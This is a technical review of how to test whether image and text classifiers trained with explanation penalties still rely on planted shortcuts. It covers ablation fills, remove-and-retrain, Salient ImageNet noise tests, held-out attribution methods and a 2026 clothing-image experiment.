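Srinivas and Fleuret offer some evidence that penalising gradients can make them more informative. They trained neural networks to classify images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and penalised the size of the whole gradient in one network. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average value. The penalised network kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary one, which could mean that its gradients were more informative or simply that it was more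 robust. To separate the two explanations, they used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. The penalised network's gradients identified the pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did.

That penalty treated every pixel alike, so the network could not lower it by moving gradients from a marked region to an unmarked one. With a mask, the network can do this, and the label loss rewards it for continuing to use the shortcut. None of these theories predicts how much a real network trained this way on real images still relies on the shortcut. However, Dembinsky and colleagues, who trained with plain input gradients, found that the maps improved more consistently than the behaviour.

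## What happens when the feature is removed: ablation tests and saliency maps

To run an ablation test on a penalised model, the experimenter replaces a region of each image, usually the mask, with something else, then measures how the model's probability or accuracy changes between the original and altered versions over many images. Stricter versions of the test show the model only the object or only the shortcut.

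Nauta and colleagues enlarged the masks for the coloured patches because a mask that is too small leaves part of the shortcut visible. If the mask is too large, it also removes some of the lesion. Choosing what to fill the masked area with is harder, because most image networks cannot process an image with a hole in it.

| Fill | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Constant colour, such as black or the average | Adds a shape with sharp edges |
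| Noise | Adds a new texture, and weak noise leaves the feature readable |
| The region's own pixels, shuffled | Keeps the colours, which may be the shortcut |
| The same region from an image of another class | Adds evidence for the other class as well as removing the original evidence |

The last weakness is that the size of the result depends on what replaces the feature. Suppose that a white square marks one class and a black square the other, and that the logit for the first class is 5*s*, where *s* is 1 for white and −1 for black. An image with a white square gets a probability of 0.993 for the first class. Replacing the square with a neutral grey one (*s* = 0) lowers this to 0.5, and replacing it with a black one lowers it to 0.007. The same model's measured reliance is therefore 0.493 with the grey square and 0.987 with the black one.

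### Fills that look like evidence

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified a flatworm photograph with some squares blacked out as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. It made such errors whether the researchers blacked out the squares with the highest attribution, those with the lowest, or random ones.

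The black squares probably changed the network's prediction because they looked like a puzzle. Flatworm photographs in the training data don't contain such squares, so the network hadn't learned to ignore them. Someone who had blacked out only the background might have concluded instead that the network relied on the background to recognise flatworms.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into squares and can process any subset of them. When they left squares out altogether, the transformer answered "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug". This comparison changes the network as well as the fill. A ResNet that they trained with half of the squares blacked out at random provides stronger evidence that the fill affected the predictions. Its predictions changed much less often when they removed squares.

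Unfamiliar fills can also make a good saliency map look no better than a bad one. For the ordinary ResNet, blacking out the squares that the attribution method LIME ranked highest changed predictions about as quickly as blacking out random squares. For the transformer, LIME's ranking clearly did better than a random ranking.

The fill matters even in a linear model, which responds in the same way to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Take the output $x_1 + 3x_2$ at the point (5, 1). Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 3, so $x_1$ seems more important. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to a feature instead changes the output by an average of 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$, which reverses the order. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. For a linear model, integrated gradients and the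 gradient multiplied by the input are among the best-scoring attribution methods when the fill is zero, and the plain gradient is among the best when noise is added.

Picard and colleagues also looked for a fill that removes information from an image while keeping it similar to the network's training images. None of the existing fills they tested did both well, so they optimised one for each network and got a better compromise. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) abandons ablation as a measure of attribution quality for its medical data, because the results depended on the fill and there was no clear way to choose one. The problem is less severe for planted shortcuts, because the experimenter knows what the image looks like without the shortcut, or with a different version of it, and can use that as the fill.

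### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with unfamiliar fills by training new networks on the altered images. Their procedure is called ROAR, for "RemOve And Retrain". It has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels in every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 30 per cent, with the average colour.
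3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, five times over.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images.

If the attribution method ranks pixels well, accuracy should fall quickly as the share grows.

As a control, Hooker and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet images. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information for fairly accurate classification, and most of the original network's failure came from the images being unfamiliar. Under ROAR, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking at finding the important pixels.

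However, ROAR tests newly trained networks rather than the existing penalised model. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in a dataset. Hooker and colleagues illustrated the difference with an artificial dataset of 16 features, all containing the same shared noise, of which only four carried information about the label. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until they began removing the informative features.

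Hooker and colleagues count the first result as a mistake, because the removed features carried no information about the label. But a least-squares model generally gives such features non-zero weights, because they help it subtract the noise they share with the informative features. The original model did rely on them, as the test without retraining correctly showed. In the skin-lesion case, retraining on images with the patches painted out would show whether a network can diagnose lesions without patches, but not whether a particular penalised network still uses them.

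ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in a dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71.0 per cent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2 per cent when they formed a rectangle, although neither pattern used any information about a model. Blurring a saliency map, which makes the removed areas more compact, improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring cannot add information about the model, so a better score does not prove that a map is more faithful.

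### Probabilities, accuracy and logits

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy after an ablation, rather than the change in a logit. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so filling in the removed feature can lower a logit without affecting the prediction. For example, if the logits of a two-class model go from 8 and 3 to 5 and 0, the first logit falls by 3 but the probability of its class stays at 0.993.

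They interpret each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, a measure of how typical an image is of a class according to the model. A drop in the logit then measures how much less typical the altered image is. An odd-looking fill could lower every class's logit at once, even if the model did not use the removed region to choose between classes. Picard and colleagues used logits to measure how much information a fill removes, so this objection applies to part of their comparison.

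Probabilities can hide the effect of removing a feature when the model is very confident. If painting out a patch lowers the difference between two logits from 10 to 5, half of the evidence is gone, but the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. The logit difference shows the change and is unaffected by a term added to both logits. Accuracy would not change in this case, but it does show whether reliance on a feature affects the model's decisions.

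### Salient ImageNet

Large ablation tests need many masks. Singla and Feizi (2021) produced them in *Salient ImageNet* by combining a network's internal features with human judgement. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, because units near the output of such networks often respond to recognisable things, such as water or a bird's head. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five units that contributed most to the class. Crowd workers saw the images that activated each unit most strongly and judged whether it responded to the object itself or to something else.

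The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, meaning that those units responded to the background or a separate object. Maps of where each unit was active then served as soft masks, with values between 0 and 1, for 52,521 images.

Singla and Feizi chose noise as the fill because ImageNet networks have not been trained on images with blacked-out regions. For an image *x* with mask *m*, the altered image is

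$$
x^* = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m),
$$

where *z* is random Gaussian noise, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength, usually 0.25. For the class "drake", a standard ResNet-50 was right on 95.4 per cent of the unaltered images. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

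In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the collection to all 1,000 classes and more than a million masks. They defined core accuracy as accuracy with noise everywhere outside the object, and spurious accuracy as accuracy with noise on the object. They reasoned that noise in a region should have no effect if the model does not use that region.

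Adding noise to the background can make the test overstate or understate a network's reliance on it. A network might not use the background's usual contents but still respond to noise there, which would exaggerate its reliance. Noise with σ = 0.25 also leaves the contents of an image recognisable, so a network may still be able to use a shortcut despite the noise, and the test would then understate its reliance.

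A model that tolerates noise well will also score highly on both measures, whatever it relies on. Singla and colleagues therefore use relative core sensitivity (RCS), which adjusts for this. With core accuracy $a_C$ and spurious accuracy $a_S$,

$$
\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_C+a_S}{2}.
$$

The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with that average. RCS is 1 if noise on the object does more damage than noise outside it and the gap is the largest possible, 0 if the damage is equal, and negative if noise outside the object does more damage.

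A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way had a core accuracy of 52.02 per cent and a spurious accuracy of 12.12 per cent. The gap is 39.90 percentage points and the average is 32.07 per cent. The largest possible gap for that average is 64.14 points, so RCS is 39.90/64.14, or 0.622. The paper gives 0.624, averaged over four training runs.

Among 42 existing models, the average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks such as ResNet and 0.23 for transformers, which suggests that the transformers relied more on the surroundings. Ordinary accuracy did not predict core accuracy well. Two convolutional networks differed by 0.37 points on unaltered images but by 9.23 points with noise outside the object. Some reliance on surroundings is reasonable, though. Singla and colleagues point out that a flame helps identify a matchstick when its brightness hides the stick.

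### Penalising gradients compared with adding noise

Singla and colleagues then used the masks for training. One method added noise outside the object in about half of the training batches. Another, saliency regularisation, was an explanation penalty on the squared gradient of the label loss outside the object. They also combined the two.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
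|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.37 ± 0.67% | 52.02 ± 1.95% | 12.12 ± 1.75% | 0.624 ± 0.035 |
| Noise outside the object | 73.74 ± 0.69% | 59.23 ± 6.36% | 11.49 ± 5.67% | 0.692 ± 0.102 |
| Saliency regularisation | 75.06 ± 0.11% | 54.37 ± 1.66% | 12.37 ± 2.39% | 0.633 ± 0.053 |
| Both | 74.95 ± 0.19% | 63.86 ± 2.92% | 8.97 ± 2.95% | 0.759 ± 0.063 |

The penalty alone raised core accuracy by 2.35 points, about a third of the gain from noise. It changed RCS by only 0.009, far less than the margins of error. These results provide little evidence that the penalty by itself made the networks rely less on the surroundings.

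One possible reason is that this penalty, unlike RRR, uses only the log-probability of the correct class, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident. The result may therefore not apply to RRR.

The comparison also favours noise training, because the test adds the same kind of noise to much the same regions. Some of the 7.21-point gain may come from learning to tolerate noise in those regions, without any change in how the network uses an ordinary background. Combining the penalty with noise training gave the best core accuracy and RCS, so the penalty may help more alongside noise than alone. The size of that extra benefit is uncertain, because there were four runs and the noise result has a margin of 6.36 points.

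### Saliency maps of models known to use a shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues tested the saliency maps of models whose reliance on a shortcut they had already measured. They gave the training images in a single class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising ten dog breeds.

As in their tests for false alarms, they scored each map by its similarity to an ideal one. On their scale, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For models that relied on the tag, similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 across four attribution methods and three tasks, so the maps usually highlighted the tag. For models that relied on the blur, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. An appendix table gives much higher values for the bone-age blur models, from 0.49 to 0.92,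 so the exact difference between tag and blur is unclear.

Even for the tag, a high score was weak evidence of reliance, because the maps of models that didn't use it often scored nearly as high. The models that used the tag scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and task, but sometimes by as little as 0.01. The exception was the input gradient on dog breeds, with a similarity score of 0.71 for the models that used the tag and 0.76 for those that didn't.

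Someone who doesn't suspect that a model relies on a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps on such images from models that did and did not rely on the tag, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. For three of the four methods, the two sets of maps had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to weak on their own scale. The maps did differ, but someone with a single model would have no second set to compare. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may be able to detect an unknown shortcut.

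Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. Some saw saliency maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. When the model relied on a planted signal, this group's median rating was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such signals. People who saw only predictions gave a median rating of 4. The maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty models.

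### Integrated gradients and ablation in language models

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) compares attribution scores with ablation effects inside two language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models judged whether a post's writer had behaved wrongly, and some prompts included a sentence suggesting that the writer had. The researchers trained a small network to adjust the model's internal activations at each token (a word or part of one) so that the model would respond as if that sentence had been added or deleted.

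They used integrated gradients to score how much each adjustment contributed, then set adjustments to zero one at a time and measured the effect. Zero is a natural replacement value because it restores the activation to what it was before the adjustment. For each response, they tested the five adjustments with the largest scores and five random ones. They compared the ranking by score with the ranking by measured effect using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

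| Score compared with the ablation effect | Gemma, median correlation | DeepSeek, median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the adjustment | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP, another attribution method | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Integrated gradients predicted the effects better than size alone, though the advantage was modest for DeepSeek. Including the highest-scoring adjustments probably raised the correlations by ensuring a wide range of scores. When Im and colleagues tested every token in ten responses, the correlations were lower, which they attribute mainly to noise among the many tokens with small scores. Individual correlations are also imprecise because each uses only ten adjustments, and correlations between unrelated rankings of ten items would have a standard deviation of about 0.33.

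These scores are for learned changes to internal activations, and neither model was trained with an explanation penalty. The results show that attribution scores can be moderately informative about ablation effects in large models, but not whether they still are after a model has been trained to lower them.

### When the map and the ablation disagree

Attribution and ablation can disagree even when both are correct, because they measure different changes. Suppose that a skin-cancer network's output is min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* is 1 if the image has a patch and *b* is 1 if it has a ruler. For an image with both, integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5 when the baseline is an image with neither. Removing only one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0, so ablating the patch alone would miss the network's dependence on it.

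Similar redundancy occurs inside language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies backup components in GPT-2 that can take over when other components are missing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranking components by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.603 to 0.753 at identifying the backups, depending on the value used to replace the removed component. The paper's conditional method, which accounts for other removals, scored 0.941 to 0.974.

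If a saliency map highlights a patch but ablating it barely changes the model's output, the model may not rely on the patch, a second feature may carry the same information, or the fill used to cover the patch may leave it detectable. Removing both features together and trying a stronger fill can help separate these explanations.

The opposite disagreement, a clean map with a large ablation effect, would be expected from a model that passes the penalty while still using the shortcut. An unfamiliar fill can produce the same pattern. One check is to apply the fill to an unmarked region of the same size, which should have a similar effect if the fill is responsible. Another is to see which class the model switches to. Nauta and colleagues found that adding a patch to malignant images made a network classify them as benign, which matches the correlation in the training data. A switch from "flatworm"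 to "crossword puzzle" suggests a problem with the fill.

The same test on a network trained without the penalty is also needed to show what the penalty changed. If attribution on the patch is much lower in the penalised network but the ablation effect is about the same, the penalty has mostly changed the saliency map. A smaller ablation effect is good evidence of reduced reliance only if the effect of ablating the unmarked region has not fallen by a similar amount, because a penalty that smooths the whole network can also make it less sensitive to the fill.

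## Checking a penalised model with attribution methods it was not trained on

Another way to check a penalised model is to draw new saliency maps with a held-out attribution method, one not used in training. If the penalty has only flattened the input gradient on a patch, a method that responds to larger changes to the input may still highlight it.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six correction methods this way:

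- RRR penalises input gradients on the masked region.
- RRR-G penalises Grad-CAM scores there instead.
- RBR ("Right for Better Reasons") multiplies the input gradient by an estimate of how changes to a training example would alter the trained model, and penalises the product.
- CDEP, the method of Rieger and colleagues, splits each logit into the masked region's contribution and a remainder, and penalises the region's contribution.
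- HINT, developed for models that combine vision and language, uses masks of the relevant region and rewards Grad-CAM maps that match them.
- CE ("counterexamples") adds copies of the training images with the masked pixels randomised. It does not penalise attributions.

The experiments used a small convolutional network trained on Decoy-MNIST and on Decoy-FMNIST, which adds the same grey squares to small pictures of clothing. For ISIC19, a set of skin-lesion images with coloured patches, they used VGG16. The results are averages over five runs.

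### The "wrong reason" score

Friedrich and colleagues drew attribution maps with the input gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME. Grad-CAM sums the gradient-weighted feature maps of the last convolutional layer and enlarges the result to the image's size. LIME repeatedly removes random segments of the image, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model that gives each segment a weight.

None of the six methods trains on LIME scores, so LIME is held out for all of them. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) points out that LIME has to fit a separate linear model for every training example, so using it as a penalty would take a lot of computation.

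The "wrong reason" score reduces each map to one number. It sets negative attributions to zero and scales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. If $\tilde a_d$ is the scaled attribution of pixel *d* and |*M*| is the number of masked pixels, then

$$
\mathrm{WR} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{d\in M}\mathbf{1}\left[\tilde a_d > \alpha\right],
$$

which is the share of masked pixels above the threshold α. Friedrich and colleagues suggest using the average pixel value across the test set's maps as α. If 4 of the 16 pixels in a grey square exceed it, the score is 25 per cent.

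A score above zero does not by itself show reliance. If the attributions were random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of the pixels in any region would exceed the average. The scaling also discards the overall size of the attributions, so dividing a whole map by 100 leaves its score unchanged. Friedrich and colleagues caution that a low score does not prove that the model uses the right features either.

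### Leftover attribution on Decoy-MNIST

| Training | Test accuracy | Gradient score | Grad-CAM score | LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no squares in the data | 98.8% | – | – | – |
| Standard | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
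| HINT | 96.6% | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| CE | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

RRR lowered the gradient score to zero, but Grad-CAM and LIME still highlighted parts of the squares. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023), a follow-up on explanatory interactive machine learning (XIL), describes such remaining highlights as continued reliance on wrong reasons. The accuracy figures do not support that description, because the RRR network was right as often as a network trained without squares, even though the square's shade usually points to the wrong digit in the test images.

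The results for CE also suggest that the attribution remaining on the squares is harmless. CE's network learned from randomised squares that they were uninformative, and its training did not use the saliency maps. It reached 98.9 per cent accuracy with a LIME score of 36.9 per cent, which is higher than RRR's score. A LIME score in the thirties may therefore be normal for a network that ignores the squares. Scores for the network trained without squares would help to check this, but neither paper reports them.

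HINT raised accuracy from 78.9 to 96.6 per cent, but the Grad-CAM score also rose, from 38.7 to 46.8 per cent, although HINT's training should have lowered it. The follow-up gives HINT's gradient score as 21.9 per cent rather than 11.9. The higher figure would put it close to the standard network's score.

These accuracies are close to the best each method could achieve, because Friedrich and colleagues chose the penalty weights by accuracy on the test images, where the shortcut no longer works.

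### A lower score with no gain in accuracy

| Training | Test accuracy on Decoy-FMNIST | Gradient score | Grad-CAM score | LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no squares in the data | 89.1% | – | – | – |
| Standard | 58.3% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| RRR | 89.4% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| RRR-G | 78.6% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| RBR | 87.6% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| CDEP | 76.7% | 15.9% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
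| HINT | 58.2% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| CE | 87.7% | 8.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |

On the clothing images, HINT lowered its own Grad-CAM score by 7 points without changing accuracy. The held-out methods gave conflicting evidence of improvement, with the gradient score rising by 4.4 points and the LIME score falling by 6.2.

Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding attention to the relevant region is not enough to overcome the shortcut. The weight of the reward may also have been too small, at 0.1 here compared with 1,000 on Decoy-MNIST.

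LIME was a good guide to which networks had improved most. Ranking the seven networks trained with squares from lowest to highest LIME score gives almost the same order as ranking them from most to least accurate. Only HINT and the standard network swap places, and their accuracies differ by 0.1 points. Grad-CAM was a worse guide, because the network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty had the lowest Grad-CAM score but came fourth in accuracy.

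LIME may do well here because, much like an ablation test, it removes parts of the image and reruns the model. But similar LIME scores can mean different things on different data. HINT's LIME score was 53.8 per cent on digits and 51.4 per cent on clothing, while its accuracy was 96.6 per cent on digits and 58.2 per cent on clothing.

### Skin-lesion images without patches

On ISIC19, RRR-G lowered the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9 per cent. Scores from attribution methods not used in training also fell, from 33.2 to 11.9 per cent for gradients and from 63.6 to 34.7 per cent for LIME. Accuracy was 88.4 per cent with and without the penalty. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the correction methods can improve a model's explanations even when accuracy doesn't change, but their test set could hardly have shown whether the network had stopped using the patches.

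Every test image with a patch had been removed, so no patch could mislead the network. Relying on patches could lower accuracy only if the network treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy and misclassified benign lesions as malignant.

Learning the patch shortcut probably has only a small effect on performance on patch-free images. Rieger and colleagues trained one network without any patched images, so it could not learn the shortcut. On patch-free test images, its AUC (the probability that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one) was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the standard network. The network trained without patched images also had fewer training images, which may have hidden some of the benefit of avoiding the shortcut.

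Nauta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they painted out the patches in the training images and retrained their network. Performance on the ordinary test images barely changed. With patches pasted beside malignant lesions, however, the retrained network recognised 51.2 per cent of the lesions and the original network only 19.1 per cent. A test with pasted patches would have been far more informative about RRR-G than the test on patch-free images.

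The supplement to the six-method comparison adds a second test set with the same malignant images but with benign images that contain patches. The standard network classified 93.0 per cent of this set correctly and the RRR-G network 92.3 per cent, compared with 88.4 per cent for both on the set without patches. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks still use the patches to some extent. But the benign lesions in the patched images may also be easier to classify, and only editing the images can separate the two explanations.

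A network that stops using patches can also turn to another shortcut. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) studies seven artefacts in skin lesion images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. Removing the patched images leaves the other six in the test set. Attribution methods that were not used in training can help find them. Friedrich and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for a network trained with RRR and found that the maps highlighted dark corners, which they had not known to be a possible shortcut.

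### Switching the correction on late

People usually discover a shortcut after training a model, so Friedrich and colleagues also tested correction at that stage. They trained networks on the two decoy datasets without correction for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), and by then the networks relied strongly on the squares. They then switched on each method and tracked test accuracy.

All the methods except CDEP and RBR recovered the lost accuracy. With RRR, the explanation penalty first rose sharply and accuracy dropped before climbing steeply. Friedrich and colleagues think better tuning would avoid the drop, and suspect that RBR also failed because it was hard to tune.

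RRR's recovery fits the earlier calculation for a logit that responds linearly to the shortcut, but the experiment covers only small networks and planted squares.

### Penalising several maps at once

The 2023 follow-up also used integrated gradients to check models on Decoy-MNIST. RRR lowered the integrated gradients score from 41.3 per cent to zero, while RRR-G lowered it only to 21.0 per cent. A hidden ramp like the one described earlier would probably have raised RRR's score above zero.

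Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting then combined the RRR, RRR-G and RBR penalties, which lowered the Grad-CAM score to 3.5 per cent and the LIME score to 27.9 per cent. Accuracy was 98.3 per cent, slightly below the 98.8 per cent of RRR alone. The extra penalties improved more of the attribution maps but not the model's behaviour, although there was almost no accuracy left to regain. Each attribution method added to the loss can also no longer serve as a held-out check.

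### Hidden computation in a text classifier

Held-out methods revealed more in a study of text. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their data marked the words that justified each label, and an extra loss pushed the model's attributions towards those words. They scored the match by AUC, which here is the percentage chance that a marked word has a higher attribution than an unmarked one. Random attributions would score 50.

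One version of the loss acted on attention weights in the model's top layer, which control how much each word contributes when the layer combines information. The AUC of these weights rose from 35.6 to 78.6, but four of five held-out scores changed by no more than 0.3 points, and the fifth rose from 59.0 to 64.5. Maps for individual layers improved only at the top, so Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the model could still use unmarked words in its lower layers, where the loss did not act.

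They then forced the loss close to its lowest possible value. When they applied the loss to attention rollout, which combines attention weights from all the layers, every held-out score improved. The score from a method called DecompX, for example, rose from 57.5 to 81.3. But the model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance, fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on reviews from the same source and from 91.2 to 89.2 on reviews from IMDb.

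Getting all the attribution methods to agree with the words people marked made the predictions worse. The reviews contained no planted shortcut, and unmarked words can carry real evidence, so the model may have lost useful information. Still, the experiment shows that matching people's markings more closely on several attribution maps does not guarantee better performance on new data.

### Errors that attribution methods share

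Agreement between two attribution methods is weaker evidence if both can fail for the same reason. The input gradient, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients all use gradients, so adding the same function of the input to every logit can distort all three if they use a single logit. LIME avoids this problem if it uses probabilities, which the added function doesn't change, but filling masked regions with values unlike the training data can distort its scores.

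*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) cites work by Dimanov and colleagues showing that many standard explanation methods can be made to understate the importance of a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, while the model's output barely changes. That manipulation was deliberate, but it shows that a model can rely on a feature even when several attribution methods suggest it doesn't.

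Correlated features cause a different problem, because a proxy can absorb the attribution of the feature it stands for (*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). Suppose the clinics that use coloured patches also have cameras that tint their photographs. A network could switch from the patch to the tint, and every attribution method would correctly give the patch a low score. Painting out the patch would not reveal the network's reliance on the tint either, but testing it on images from other clinics might.

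No attribution method is generally accepted as the standard for deciding which map is right when maps disagree. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) tested eight methods with six network architectures and four datasets, and the ranking of the methods changed with the setting. Rankings were much more stable between stages of the same training run.

The most useful held-out method is one that works differently from the penalised method, such as LIME for a model trained with a gradient penalty. Researchers need to compare its score on the penalised model with its scores on a standard network and, where possible, a network trained without the shortcut. If the penalised model's score stays close to the standard network's, an ablation test can show whether the shortcut feature still affects predictions. The test is still needed if the score is low.

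## Three planted shortcuts: the 2026 clothing-image experiment

Dembinsky and colleagues planted shortcuts in small pictures of clothing and trained networks with four objectives that use a mask. They then evaluated the same networks with a shifted test set, ablation tests and six attribution methods. The objectives that most improved the saliency maps improved accuracy only slightly once the shortcut stopped working.

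### The images and the networks

Each image shows a clothing item from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures in ten classes, pasted onto a colour photograph from CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. The researchers resized and rotated the item and placed it at random, and the network had to classify it. The masks mark the item, which the network should use, whereas RRR's masks mark what the network should ignore.

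The three shortcuts imitate problems in real data:

- **Patch:** a square in the upper left corner, whose colour goes with the class of the item, like a marker in a skin photograph.
- **Background:** the CIFAR-10 class of the photograph behind the item goes with the item's class.
- **Colour cast:** a tint over the whole image, including the item, goes with the class, as it might if hospitals used different scanners.

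Each shortcut matched the item's class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the 20,000 training images. Even at 95 per cent, it was wrong in about 1,000 of them. In the shifted test set of 5,000 images, it matched 10 per cent of the time, which is chance. At the 95 per cent level, a network that used only the shortcut would therefore score 95 per cent on the ordinary test set and 10 per cent on the shifted one.

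Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They ran each objective five times at each of five strengths, ran the uncorrected networks ten times, and reported medians. The results below are for ResNet18 unless stated otherwise. The transformer showed the same trends, but it started out more accurate and had less room to improve.

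### Four training objectives

Ying, Hase and Bansal designed the objectives for networks that answer questions about pictures (*VisFIS*, 2022). Training minimises the label loss plus λ times one of the objectives, where λ is between 0.05 and 1. Let *E* be the mask, and let *a* be the map of absolute input gradients for the correct class, scaled to sum to 1.

| Objective | Added loss | What it rewards |
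|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Cross-entropy of $f(x_E)$ with the label | Naming the item when everything around it is a plain average colour |
| Uncertainty | KL divergence between a uniform distribution and $f(x_{\setminus E})$ | Giving each class a probability of 10 per cent when a disc covers the item |
| Invariance | $\sum_{d\notin E} a_d$ | Low attribution outside the item |
| Alignment | $1-\cos(a,E)$ | An attribution map that matches the mask |

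Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the images that the network trains on. Invariance and Alignment constrain the attribution map instead, so they are the explanation penalties in this comparison.

The two penalties treat attribution within the item differently. Suppose the item covers four pixels and all the attribution falls on one of them. Invariance is zero because no attribution falls outside the item. Alignment is 0.5, since it reaches zero only when the attribution is spread evenly across the whole item. A network that recognises a pullover by its sleeves would satisfy Invariance but not Alignment.

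Scaling the map also makes Invariance quite different from RRR. If the gradients add up to 6 outside the item and 2 on it, the loss is 0.75. Training can lower this to 0.25 by raising the gradients on the item to 18, without reducing the network's response to the item's surroundings. That change would not lower the RRR penalty. Shrinking all the gradients together doesn't lower the Invariance loss, so Invariance lacks RRR's smoothing effect.

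### Accuracy when the shortcut stops working

The uncorrected networks used the shortcuts. As the correlation rose, their accuracy rose on the ordinary test set and fell on the shifted one, most steeply for the patch and the colour cast.

Changing the inputs raised accuracy on the shifted set by up to 4.8 points on average, while the attribution constraints raised it by at most 1.6 points. The sufficiency objective produced the clearest gains, for patches and for strongly correlated backgrounds, while the uncertainty objective rarely helped. None of the objectives made a noteworthy difference on images with no planted shortcut, and the gains were small at weak correlations, where there was little to correct.

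Sufficiency works even though it never penalises the use of a patch. The network still trains on the full images, where the patch predicts the label. But it must also classify items shown on a plain background, so it has to learn their shapes, and the patch then adds less information about the label. This may be why Sufficiency reduces the problem without removing it.

A network can satisfy Uncertainty by detecting the disc, giving even probabilities whenever one is present, and still using the patch in every normal image. The method seems to target the shortcut more directly because it trains the network to be unsure when only the surroundings are visible, but it leaves a loophole similar to the one in a gradient penalty. It is unknown whether the networks used it.

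Dembinsky and colleagues also combined all four objectives, each at the strength that had worked best on its own. The combination helped with some patches, but it often substantially reduced accuracy on the ordinary test set and did not reliably match the best single objective. Ying and colleagues had found the combination best in their tests. Tuning the four strengths together might have improved the results here.

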